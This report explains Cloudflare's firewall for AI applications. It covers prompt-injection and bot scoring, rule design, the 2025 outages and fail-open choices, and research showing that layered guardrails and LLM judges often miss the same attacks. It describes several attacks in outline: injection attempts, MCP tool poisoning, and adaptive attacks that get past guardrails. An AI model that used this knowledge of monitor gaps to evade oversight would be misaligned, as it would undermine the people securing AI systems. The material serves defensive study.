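Suppose a customer types a question into an online bookshop's chatbot. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* describes what happens before the question reaches the shop.

1. The request goes to the nearest Cloudflare data centre, which checks whether the shop's address leads to an AI application. Cloudflare recognises these applications by their behaviour. Most take more than a second to respond, and 80% send data at less than 4 kilobytes per second.
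2. Software looks for the prompt inside the request. It knows the formats that the main AI companies use, and if none fits, it scans the whole request body. A customer's name in a separate field could then set off a personal-data warning.
3. Separate detectors look for personal data, unsafe topics and prompt injection, all at the same time.
4. The WAF adds the results to what it already knows about the request and applies the shop's rules. It can block the request, log it, let it through or set a challenge, a test that is hard for bots to pass.

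The detectors check only requests in JSON, a common format for data sent between programs, so prompts sent in another format go unchecked. Automatic discovery also needs enough traffic, so it may miss a new chatbot with few visitors.

To detect unsafe topics, Cloudflare chose Llama Guard 3, an open model that sorts text into 13 categories such as hate and self-harm. Radwan and Deschamps, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, warn that the model has no information about events after its training, which matters for categories like elections and defamation. Each detector has at most two seconds, after which the WAF proceeds with the results it has. This limits how long a slow check can delay a customer, but the prompt may go through without that check's result.

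### What a rule can combine

Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists the results a rule can use. The table adds the bot score, which comes from a separate Cloudflare product.

| Signal | What a rule can test | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Score from 1 (very suspicious) to 99 | Challenge the sender if the score is below 40 |
| Personal data | Whether the prompt contains any, and which type | Block prompts that contain card numbers |
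| Unsafe topic | Whether the prompt touches on one, and which | Log prompts about hate for review |
| Custom topic | Score from 1 (closely related) to 99 | Detect questions about a competitor |
| Prompt length | Estimated number of tokens | Limit how many long prompts one address can send |
| Bot score | Score from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 | Add to any of the above |

Rules can also use facts about the request, such as the country or network it comes from. Cloudflare's *Example mitigation rules* includes one for a bank whose staff need to enter customers' card numbers into an AI assistant. The rule allows card numbers from the bank's own network and blocks them from anywhere else. A guardrail that received only the text could not tell these requests apart.

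Rate limits work similarly. Cloudflare's *Token counting* suggests allowing each network address ten prompts of more than 2,000 tokens per minute. This would restrain one careless or abusive client, but a campaign like those against Claude, spread over thousands of addresses, could stay below the limit.

### A rule with two conditions

Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* gives a rule that blocks a request if its injection score is below 30 and its bot score is below 20. Lower scores mean higher risk on both scales, so the rule blocks prompts that look at least moderately like an injection and probably came from a bot.

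The bookshop might receive these four requests. The scores are invented.

| Request | Injection score | Bot score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks the chatbot to play a pirate who disobeys orders | 25 | 90 | Allowed |
| The shop's own monitoring program asks for the opening hours | 90 | 5 | Allowed |
| A script tries hundreds of ways to make the chatbot ignore its instructions | 25 | 5 | Blocked |
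| A person tries the same thing by hand | 25 | 90 | Allowed |

A rule that used only the injection score would block the novelist. Cloudflare acknowledges that creative writing can resemble an injection attempt, so it treats scores from 20 to 49 as only moderately suspicious. Relying on the bot score alone would block the monitoring program, and many other programs have good reasons to visit a website.

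The fourth request shows the drawback of requiring both conditions. The shop could add another rule that blocks every prompt with an injection score below 20, whoever sends it, but that would not stop a hand-typed attack with a score of 25. A challenge would not stop it either, because a person can pass it.

Cloudflare says in its documentation that combining signals "significantly reduces false positives". A rule with an added condition can't block any request that the original rule allowed. It therefore can't create new false blocks, but it also can't catch attacks that the original rule missed, and it may let more through. The documentation gives no error rates for rules with or without the second signal. The second signal also helps less if the two scores usually rise and fall together.

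### Documented functions and sales claims

Cloudflare documents the fields, the parallel checks and the two-second limit, but claims about how well they work have less support. In its launch announcement, Cloudflare argues that products that see only AI traffic can't connect a suspicious prompt with an IP address that has been probing the login page. That is true of a product working alone, but a company could build the connection itself by passing its WAF's bot score to a separate guardrail. Cloudflare's advantage is that customers get the connection ready-made. In its reference architecture, Cloudflare also claims better performance than competing designs but reports no comparison.

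Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (September 2026) reported gaps in the WAF's detection after a test in which software adapted each request to the WAF's previous response. In independent tests by Mishra and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 did poorly on the CoSafe attacks. However, those attacks took several turns, and the researchers tested the model outside Cloudflare's product.

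Blocked prompts can also be hard to investigate. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* explains that normal operation records details of a request but not the prompt. A separate log mode stores the full request in encrypted form, but its three fixed rules do not depend on the size of the scores. A shop that switches log mode off after testing protects its customers' privacy, but its staff may be unable to tell whether a customer's complaint about a block is justified.

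The product doesn't check the model's answers for unsafe content. Cloudflare sells that check through AI Gateway, a separate proxy between an application and its model. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes how the gateway runs both prompts and answers through Llama Guard. As with NeuralTrust's products, a customer who wants both sets of checks needs more than one connection point.

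### Two outages in three weeks

Neither outage was an attack. In both cases, Cloudflare sent a faulty change to its whole network within seconds.

| | 18 November 2025 | 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An oversized file used by bot detection | Switching off a WAF testing tool |
| Main disruption | 11:20 to 14:30 UTC | 08:47 to 09:12 UTC |
| Share of traffic | Most core traffic; no percentage given | About 28% of web traffic on the network |

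In November, the fault began in a file for Bot Management, the system that produces bot scores. The file lists the characteristics of a request that the scoring model uses, and Cloudflare rebuilds it every five minutes to keep up with new bots. In its report on the outage, Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers had changed the permissions on a database. A query that used to return each characteristic once now returned duplicates as well, because it did not specify which part of the database to read. The file grew beyond the limit of 200 characteristics, and the software that routes traffic crashed when it tried to load it. (Cloudflare normally used about 60, so doubling alone would not have reached the limit. The report also says the number of rows "more than" doubled.)

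Engineers had changed only part of the database at first, so some of the new files were good and some were bad. The network recovered and failed repeatedly, which made the team suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down at the same time by coincidence.

The main disruption lasted about three hours and ten minutes, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan that followed, puts the length at about two hours and ten minutes and does not explain the difference. According to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring service, the affected companies included X, OpenAI and Anthropic.

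Many customers could not change their settings during the outage because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel uses Turnstile, its own bot test, which had also failed. Customers who were already logged in or had an access token for their software could still make changes.

The December outage began when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from React2Shell, the flaw in the web framework React, by increasing the amount of each request that the WAF could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). It introduced this change gradually, but an internal tool for testing new WAF rules could not handle the larger size. Engineers switched the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. They had never used this off switch on that type of rule, and doing so exposed a bug that had existed for years in the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software.

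The outage took down only websites that both ran the older software and had turned on the protection of Cloudflare's managed WAF rules. Cloudflare also writes in the report that both outages caused errors for nearly all its customers, which does not fit the figure of 28%.

### Failing open and failing closed

A safety layer *fails open* if it lets traffic through when it can't complete a check, and *fails closed* if it blocks the traffic. Failing closed causes an outage for honest users when the check breaks. Failing open keeps the service running, but attackers can get through until someone fixes the check.

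In December, failing open would have kept the affected sites online. But it would also have removed the WAF rules meant to protect sites that had not yet fixed the React flaw, which attackers could use to run code on the server. For a site that only displays train times, 25 minutes offline might have been less harmful than losing that protection.

The choice can differ within one service. If the prompt check fails, the bookshop could let its chatbot keep recommending novels but stop it from issuing refunds.

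A rule can also fail open or closed by accident, depending on how the software represents a missing score. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a score of 0 means Cloudflare did not evaluate the request. During the November outage, the older traffic software gave every request a score of 0, which is below any threshold, so rules meant to block bots also blocked people. A missing injection score is instead set to 100, according to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, so a rule for scores below 30 does not match the request.

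The bookshop's rule would therefore have failed in different ways depending on which score was missing. It would have blocked the novelist if every bot score were 0, and nobody, not even the script, if every injection score were 100. The shop could prevent the first problem by requiring a bot score between 1 and 19, but the rule would then fail open whenever the bot score was missing, and the shop would have to decide whether it preferred that to blocking customers like the novelist.

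### Is one shared layer riskier than several?

Suppose a company needs a WAF, a bot check and a prompt check, and each supplier is down 0.1% of the time, or 8.8 hours a year. The company could buy all three checks from one supplier, whose outages disable them together, or from three suppliers that fail independently.

| | If checks fail closed: service offline | If checks fail open: no checks working |
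|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 8.8 hours a year | 8.8 hours a year |
| Three suppliers | About 26 hours a year | Less than a second a year |

If the checks fail closed, using three suppliers is worse for this company, because an outage at any one of them can stop the service. If they fail open, using three suppliers is much safer. At least one check would be missing for about 26 hours a year, but the others would nearly always keep working. The objection to a shared layer is therefore strongest when the layer fails open.

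Checks bought from different vendors may not fail independently. IBM, for example, sells Cloudflare's security products to its own cloud customers, so a company that bought one check from IBM and another from Cloudflare might lose both in a single Cloudflare outage.

The calculation also covers only one company. When thousands of companies depend on the same supplier and it fails, their services fail together, and customers may find that the alternatives are down too. The November outage hit two competing AI companies at the same time.

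A standby supplier reduces this dependence, but the company has to keep two sets of rules up to date and be able to switch between them. Bypassing the firewall in a hurry is also risky. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask themselves, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent. A company that forgot to undo such a change might have stayed unprotected long after Cloudflare recovered.

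### What Cloudflare changed

On 19 December 2025, Cloudflare published a repair plan that it aimed to finish by the end of March. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported on 1 May that the work was complete and would have prevented both outages.

The most important change is the staged release of configuration changes. Cloudflare now sends most of them to a small share of its traffic first, watches for errors and reverses the release if any appear, as it already did with new software. This process covers files like the one that failed in November and switches like the one that failed in December.

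Cloudflare also changed what its software does when it receives a file it can't read. The software first goes back to the last version that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If that version is unavailable, the software fails open or closed, depending on which Cloudflare considers less harmful for that service. Bot detection now fails open. In November, the older file would probably have kept bot detection running with slightly outdated information. An older file would have done little in December, when the setting was readable and the bug was in the code that acted on it, so the relevant protection there is the staged release.

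Other changes should shorten future outages. Cloudflare gave its staff backup ways into 18 important internal services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026. Software now checks new code against a set of engineering rules, one of which bans the programming shortcut that caused the November crash.

Staged releases mean that a new defence takes longer to reach everyone. Cloudflare had built its instant updates partly to respond quickly to new attacks, though it now says such speed is rarely necessary. In one system that Cloudflare has divided into separate groups of customers, those on free plans receive changes first, so they are the most likely to encounter a fault. Cloudflare is still extending this arrangement to other systems.

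It is too early to judge whether the work has made large outages rarer. Cloudflare had another incident on 22 January 2026, when an automated configuration error made a router in Miami send out incorrect routing information. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) lists Cloudflare among the companies responsible for the year's biggest cloud outages up to July.

### What the firewall still cannot see

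In the marketplace example, where a new user asks a chatbot to write and publish an advertisement, Cloudflare's product would let a single rule use the prompt, the network address and the bot score. But the marketplace would still hold information that Cloudflare does not normally receive.

Cloudflare may see someone register an account, but it would not normally know the account's history, such as whether the person has ever completed a sale or whether their last ten customers asked for refunds. Cloudflare is testing a partial solution called Account Abuse Protection, which gives each user of a website a coded identifier that rules can refer to. The identifier differs from one website to another, so it can't link one person's accounts across two marketplaces.

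Cloudflare also can't see what the chatbot does inside the company, such as publishing the advertisement. As with Uber's guardrail, the marketplace needs a separate check on the chatbot's actions.

Finally, if a moderator removes the advertisement as a scam, that does not change Cloudflare's rules. The marketplace could use the coded identifier to block that user at the firewall. Alternatively, Cloudflare can pass its fraud signals to the marketplace's servers, where the marketplace could compare them with sales records and moderators' decisions. It might then hold a new seller's first advertisement for review if the seller also looked like a bot. The marketplace would have to build and maintain that connection itself.

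## Why separate layers miss together, and what sharing signals changes

A marketplace deciding whether to connect Cloudflare's signals to its own sales records will find uneven guidance in the cases so far, because the companies faced different problems and few measured how their layers perform together.

| Case | What crossed the layers, or could | Kind of gap | What the defence joined | Measured result |
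|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou | Illegal video from thousands of new accounts | Response, perhaps also weak-signal | Nothing known | No internal figures published |
| Lenovo | A script in a chatbot's answer | Coverage | Nothing | Researchers captured session cookies |
| Copying of Claude | Ordinary requests from about 24,000 accounts | Weak-signal | Records of many accounts | Anthropic estimates 90–99% less harvested data after all its measures |
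| Session scoring | A request split over several turns | Weak-signal | Turns of one conversation | The CRA formula did little better than guessing; a small network did better |
| JANUS | One web attack in several forms | Coverage | Rules at three layers | 6.2% of attacks succeeded, against 18.8% for the best rival |
| eBay and Uber | Text that breaks privacy or job rules | Coverage | Checks on text | Uber's wrong approvals fell from 25.0% to 4.7% in a benchmark; eBay published no comparable figure |
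| Generative Application Firewall | Prompts, tool calls, conversations | Coverage and weak-signal | Nearly all checks, on paper | None |
| Cloudflare | Prompt injection sent by bots | Weak-signal | Prompt and bot scores | No error rates for combined rules |

Only the JANUS tests measured how often attacks got past a full set of different layers. Each of the three failures came mainly from a different gap, so no single remedy would have fixed them all.

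### How often every layer misses

For three layers A, B and C, the probability of a joint miss is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses given A missed) × P(C misses given both missed)

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But the second and third layers usually miss more than 10% of the attacks that reach them, because an attack that has already passed one layer is more likely than average to be hard to detect.

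The third term should be 20% for JANUS's system rules, because they missed four of the 20 attacks that had passed the other two layers.

Coverage gaps matter even more. Suppose 5% of attacks lie outside the scope of all three layers, and each layer independently misses 10% of the rest. The share of attacks that get through is then 5% + 95% × 0.1%, or about 5.1%. Halving every layer's miss rate would only reduce this to 5.01%, but adding a check that caught half of the uncovered attacks would reduce it to about 2.6%.

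Testing the layers one at a time would hide the problem. Each layer would appear to miss 14.5% of attacks (the uncovered 5% plus a tenth of the rest). Multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.3%, about one-seventeenth of the true rate.

A company can't measure its joint miss rate, the share of attacks that get past every layer, from its logs, because no layer flagged those attacks. It has to send known attacks through the whole system, or wait for fraud reports and complaints to reveal what got through.

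### Do AI guardrails fail on the same cases?

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate for two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If each layer misses 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% when *ρ* is 0, 4.6% when it is 0.4, and 10% when it is 1, in which case the second layer catches nothing that the first missed.

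Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. The test had 1,119 actions, 560 of which a safe system should block. One layer used 174 fixed text patterns, and four others used language models as judges.

| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
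| Fixed rules and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |

The last column shows how many independent layers would let through the same share of attacks as the real pair. It is ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the pair's measured joint miss rate and *g*, the geometric mean of the two layers' miss rates, is the miss rate assumed for each independent layer. The two judges together were worth about one and a third independent layers.

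Using judges from different companies helped little. Together, a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were equivalent to 1.26 layers when Yang counted referrals to a human as misses. Both read the same text, and if one language model classifies a command as harmless, another may well do the same.

Improving a single layer can also be wasted effort. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's misses fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A buyer who compared only the rule layer's scores would have paid for rules that added no protection.

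These results do not prove that rules and judges are independent. All the main test actions came from the project that built the rule layer. On the actions the rules had not been tuned for, they missed 52.9% of those they should have blocked. On another team's collection of risky commands, pairs of rules and judges fell about halfway between independence and complete overlap. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the defences, and someone who knew the fixed patterns could evade them.

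Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an open AI model against attackers that adapted. The safeguards included a guardrail model, filters on the prompt's wording and detectors that read the protected model's internal activity. Without any safeguard, 74% of the main attacks succeeded. The guardrail model alone reduced this to 3%, while five of the other six made no clear difference. A second kind of attacker succeeded against the guardrail model 19% of the time. The number of layers was therefore a poor guide to how much protection they gave.

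Pairs that excluded the guardrail model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, but these are only partly evidence of shared weaknesses because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this difference removed 71% of the pairs' average correlation. Even on the unprotected model, two separate runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62. Replacing one filter with another might not help much with requests that the underlying model readily answers.

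The formula also applies only when both layers see the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked each safeguard separately, with prompts adapted to it, to find which harmful requests can get past each one. Because a prompt that gets past the first safeguard may still fail against the second, they also attacked the assembled system. In every comparison with enough successful attacks to be informative, more got through than expected from the separate tests.

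### Do web firewalls overlap too?

In *On the Detection Capabilities of Signature-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Díaz-Verdejo, Muñoz-Calle and colleagues (2022) tested how well two WAFs, ModSecurity and Nemesida, detect web attacks, along with InspectorLog, which applies rules written for the intrusion detector Snort. On average over seven collections, ModSecurity missed 48% of attacks, Nemesida 36% and InspectorLog 21%, using medium settings where the product offered a choice.

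If the detectors had failed independently within each collection, about 4% of attacks would have passed all three. The measured average was about 7%, and the rate was higher than predicted in every collection. The detectors' misses therefore overlapped, but much less than those of Yang's two judges, perhaps because each product used its own set of rules.

Detectors that watch different parts of a system may complement one another better than detectors that watch the same part. In *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems*, Algaith, Elia and colleagues (2017) tested 36 pairs of detectors on three web applications under SQL injection attacks. The largest gains came from pairs that combined different types of detector, such as one that read the web server's log and one that watched database commands. Several such pairs caught considerably more attacks without additional false alarms. However,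 the test used at most 97 legitimate actions per application, so it could easily have missed rare false alarms.

### Adding up weak signals

Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, so the odds are 1 to 999. Three layers each report a signal that is five times as common among attackers as among honest users. If the signals are independent within each group, the odds become

(1/999) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/999

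The probability that the user is an attacker is 125/(125 + 999), or about 11%, up from 0.1%. This may justify a CAPTCHA or a manual review. A ban would be much harder to defend, because it would affect about eight honest users for every attacker. Even six independent signals of this strength would only raise the probability to 94%.

The calculation goes wrong if the signals repeat the same information. For example, the three signals might be an unfamiliar device, a new network address and a login from another city. A customer who buys a phone on holiday would trigger all three.

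| What the three signals contain | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent pieces of evidence | 125 | 11.1% |
| Two pieces, one of them counted twice | 25 | 2.4% |
| One piece, counted three times | 5 | 0.5% |

A system that assumed independence would report 11% in all three rows. To avoid this error, the company should use past cases to estimate how often the signals occur together among attackers and among honest users. If there are too few confirmed attacks for a good estimate, it is safer to count closely related signals as one.

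### The price of stacking blocks

When any layer can block a request, false blocks add up. Three independent layers that each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests together block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. On a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day, that is nearly 300,000 false blocks, compared with 100,000 for a single layer. The total would be lower if the layers tended to wrongly block the same requests, but more attacks would get through if they also tended to miss the same attacks.

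Díaz-Verdejo and colleagues also ran their three detectors on real traffic to a public web server.

| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Nemesida alone | 2,127 | 424 |
| Any of the three | 2,266 | 94,661 |
| At least two | 1,624 | 12,693 |
| All three | 1,308 | 0 |

Adding the other two detectors to Nemesida caught 139 more attacks but raised more than 94,000 additional false alerts. A majority vote caught fewer attacks than Nemesida alone and raised more false alerts. But Nemesida happened to suit this traffic. InspectorLog caught more attacks in the earlier test.

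Tuning helped far more than voting. One InspectorLog rule flagged requests for robots.txt, a file that search engines routinely read, and produced 53,738 alerts. The researchers reviewed the worst rules and switched them off. This took about 17 hours and removed all of InspectorLog's false alerts on this traffic without losing a true one. They did not test the tuned rules on new traffic.

Testing layers separately can underestimate false blocks as well as misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from the results of individual layers that their full system would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some layers changed the prompt or the model's instructions before later layers acted. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, because the prompts in tests of this kind often resemble harmful ones.

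The result also depends on whether a company counts requests referred to a human as positives. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own system and found a false-positive rate of 11.70% if referrals counted as positives and 1.51% if only outright denials did. They then added a language model that took 2.5 seconds to review each doubtful case and turned 1,492 referrals into denials. When referrals already count as positives, this changes neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate. The model could still save reviewers time, but only if enough of its denials are correct.

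### Four degrees of integration

A company can join its layers without replacing them with one system.

| Degree | Gap it can help close | Data it needs | Failure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identifiers and logs | Response: investigators can trace an attack sooner | The same request, session and account identifiers in every record | One leak exposes a fuller history of each user |
| Shared scores | Weak-signal: one layer can use another's evidence | Scores with a known meaning, a time and an identifier | A wrong or missing score affects several layers |
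| One policy engine | Weak-signal and response: one set of rules can act at several enforcement points | Scores from every layer and authority to act on them | One bad rule can stop legitimate users everywhere |
| One model | Weak-signal: it may find combinations nobody wrote a rule for | Text, requests and account history in one place | One blind spot affects every decision |

Shared identifiers take the least effort to add, and the other steps depend on them. They stop nothing by themselves, because someone still has to read the records and act.

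A shared score is useful only if the receiving team knows how much more common that score is among attackers than among honest users. The team also needs to know when the score was calculated, because a low score from before an account was stolen could be misleading.

A policy engine works like the policy manager in IBM's OneShield, but uses scores from every layer. During an attack like the one on Kuaishou, it could suspend broadcasts by new accounts without waiting for several departments to agree. But its owner would need authority over the streaming system, and granting that authority is partly a management decision. A faulty change could also spread quickly, as happened in Cloudflare's outages.

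A single model would share signals most fully, but this approach has the least direct evidence behind it. None of the cases tested a model that judged web requests and account behaviour as well as text. Such a model would combine signals without a fixed formula, though its developers would find it harder to explain a ban or correct one type of error without affecting others.

None of these steps closes a coverage gap like Lenovo's unless someone also adds the missing check.

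### Who is responsible at the boundary?

Checks are often missing where one team's system hands over to another's. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AI systems that connect to tools through MCP. They mapped 49 attacks to six layers: the model, the application around it, the client software, the tool's server, the network, and the registry that lists available tools. A different organisation may control each layer.

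Each attack can be assigned a primary defender, which is the earliest layer with enough information and authority to prevent it, and a fallback, which limits the damage if the primary defender fails. For example, a tool may behave well until a registry approves it and then turn malicious. The registry should check the tool before listing it, but it has access only to the tool's description and declared functions, so the application that runs the tool has to monitor what it does afterwards.

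Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that existing defences "fail silently at layer boundaries", because nobody has specified what should happen when one of them misses an attack. They compared 13 defences with their list of attacks. Eleven covered tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, but only one covered interception of messages between client and server. They judged coverage from each defence's design and did not run the attacks, so a defence counted as covering an attack may still miss it.

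The same exercise would be useful for the layers of an ordinary online service. For Lenovo's chatbot, the support console would be the primary defence and the browser's security policy would be the fallback. For livestreams, the broadcast-permission check could come first, with a named employee authorised to suspend new accounts if it failed. Writing down these roles needs no shared software, but it would expose assumptions such as "the other team cleans the text".

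### The case for keeping layers separate

The measurements give some support for keeping layers separate, provided that they work differently. In Yang's main tests, adding fixed rules to a group of judges helped more than adding another judge, even though the rules captured much less of the meaning. A company that replaced both with one large model might improve its average accuracy but miss the attacks that only the rules caught.

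Separation also limits who can see personal data. A moderator does not need a customer's payment history to recognise a violent video, and an outside firewall supplier should not need a copy of every private chat. If someone breaks into one layer, they get only the data it holds. Separation can also stop a fault in one layer from spreading to the others, provided each layer lets traffic through when it fails.

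Layers can share their conclusions while keeping their data and methods separate. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a system built this way for AI agents that change cloud systems. Several AI reviewers examine each proposed change but cannot make it themselves. Each reviewer sees only the system data its role permits and returns a signed vote with a confidence score. A separate gate verifies the signatures and combines the votes, and certain reviewers can veto a change.

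In artificial scenarios, this mixed panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes. A panel from one model family approved 21.0%, no better than the 18.5% for an AI that checked its own proposal. But the single-family panel used only a small, fast model, while the mixed panel also had access to stronger ones, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of variety. When He and Yu simulated fully correlated errors, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes, compared with 0.1% when errors were uncorrelated.

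He and Yu's result seems to conflict with Yang's finding that judges from different companies still fail together. One likely explanation is that He and Yu's reviewers also had different tasks and saw different data. When the reviewers all had generic instructions instead of specialist roles, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%. This suggests that a second reviewer is most useful when it has a different task or different evidence, and that changing only the supplier may help much less.

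Sharing conclusions can still make layers fail together. Suppose a guardrail relaxes its checks for customers whom risk control considers trustworthy. If an attacker steals a long-standing account and risk control mistakenly still trusts it, the attacker would face a weaker guardrail too. A safer arrangement lets a bad score tighten another layer's checks but never lets a good score loosen them. If the score is missing, each layer keeps its ordinary settings. Honest customers with bad scores would face more checks, so they need a way to correct a mistaken score before it affects every layer's checks.
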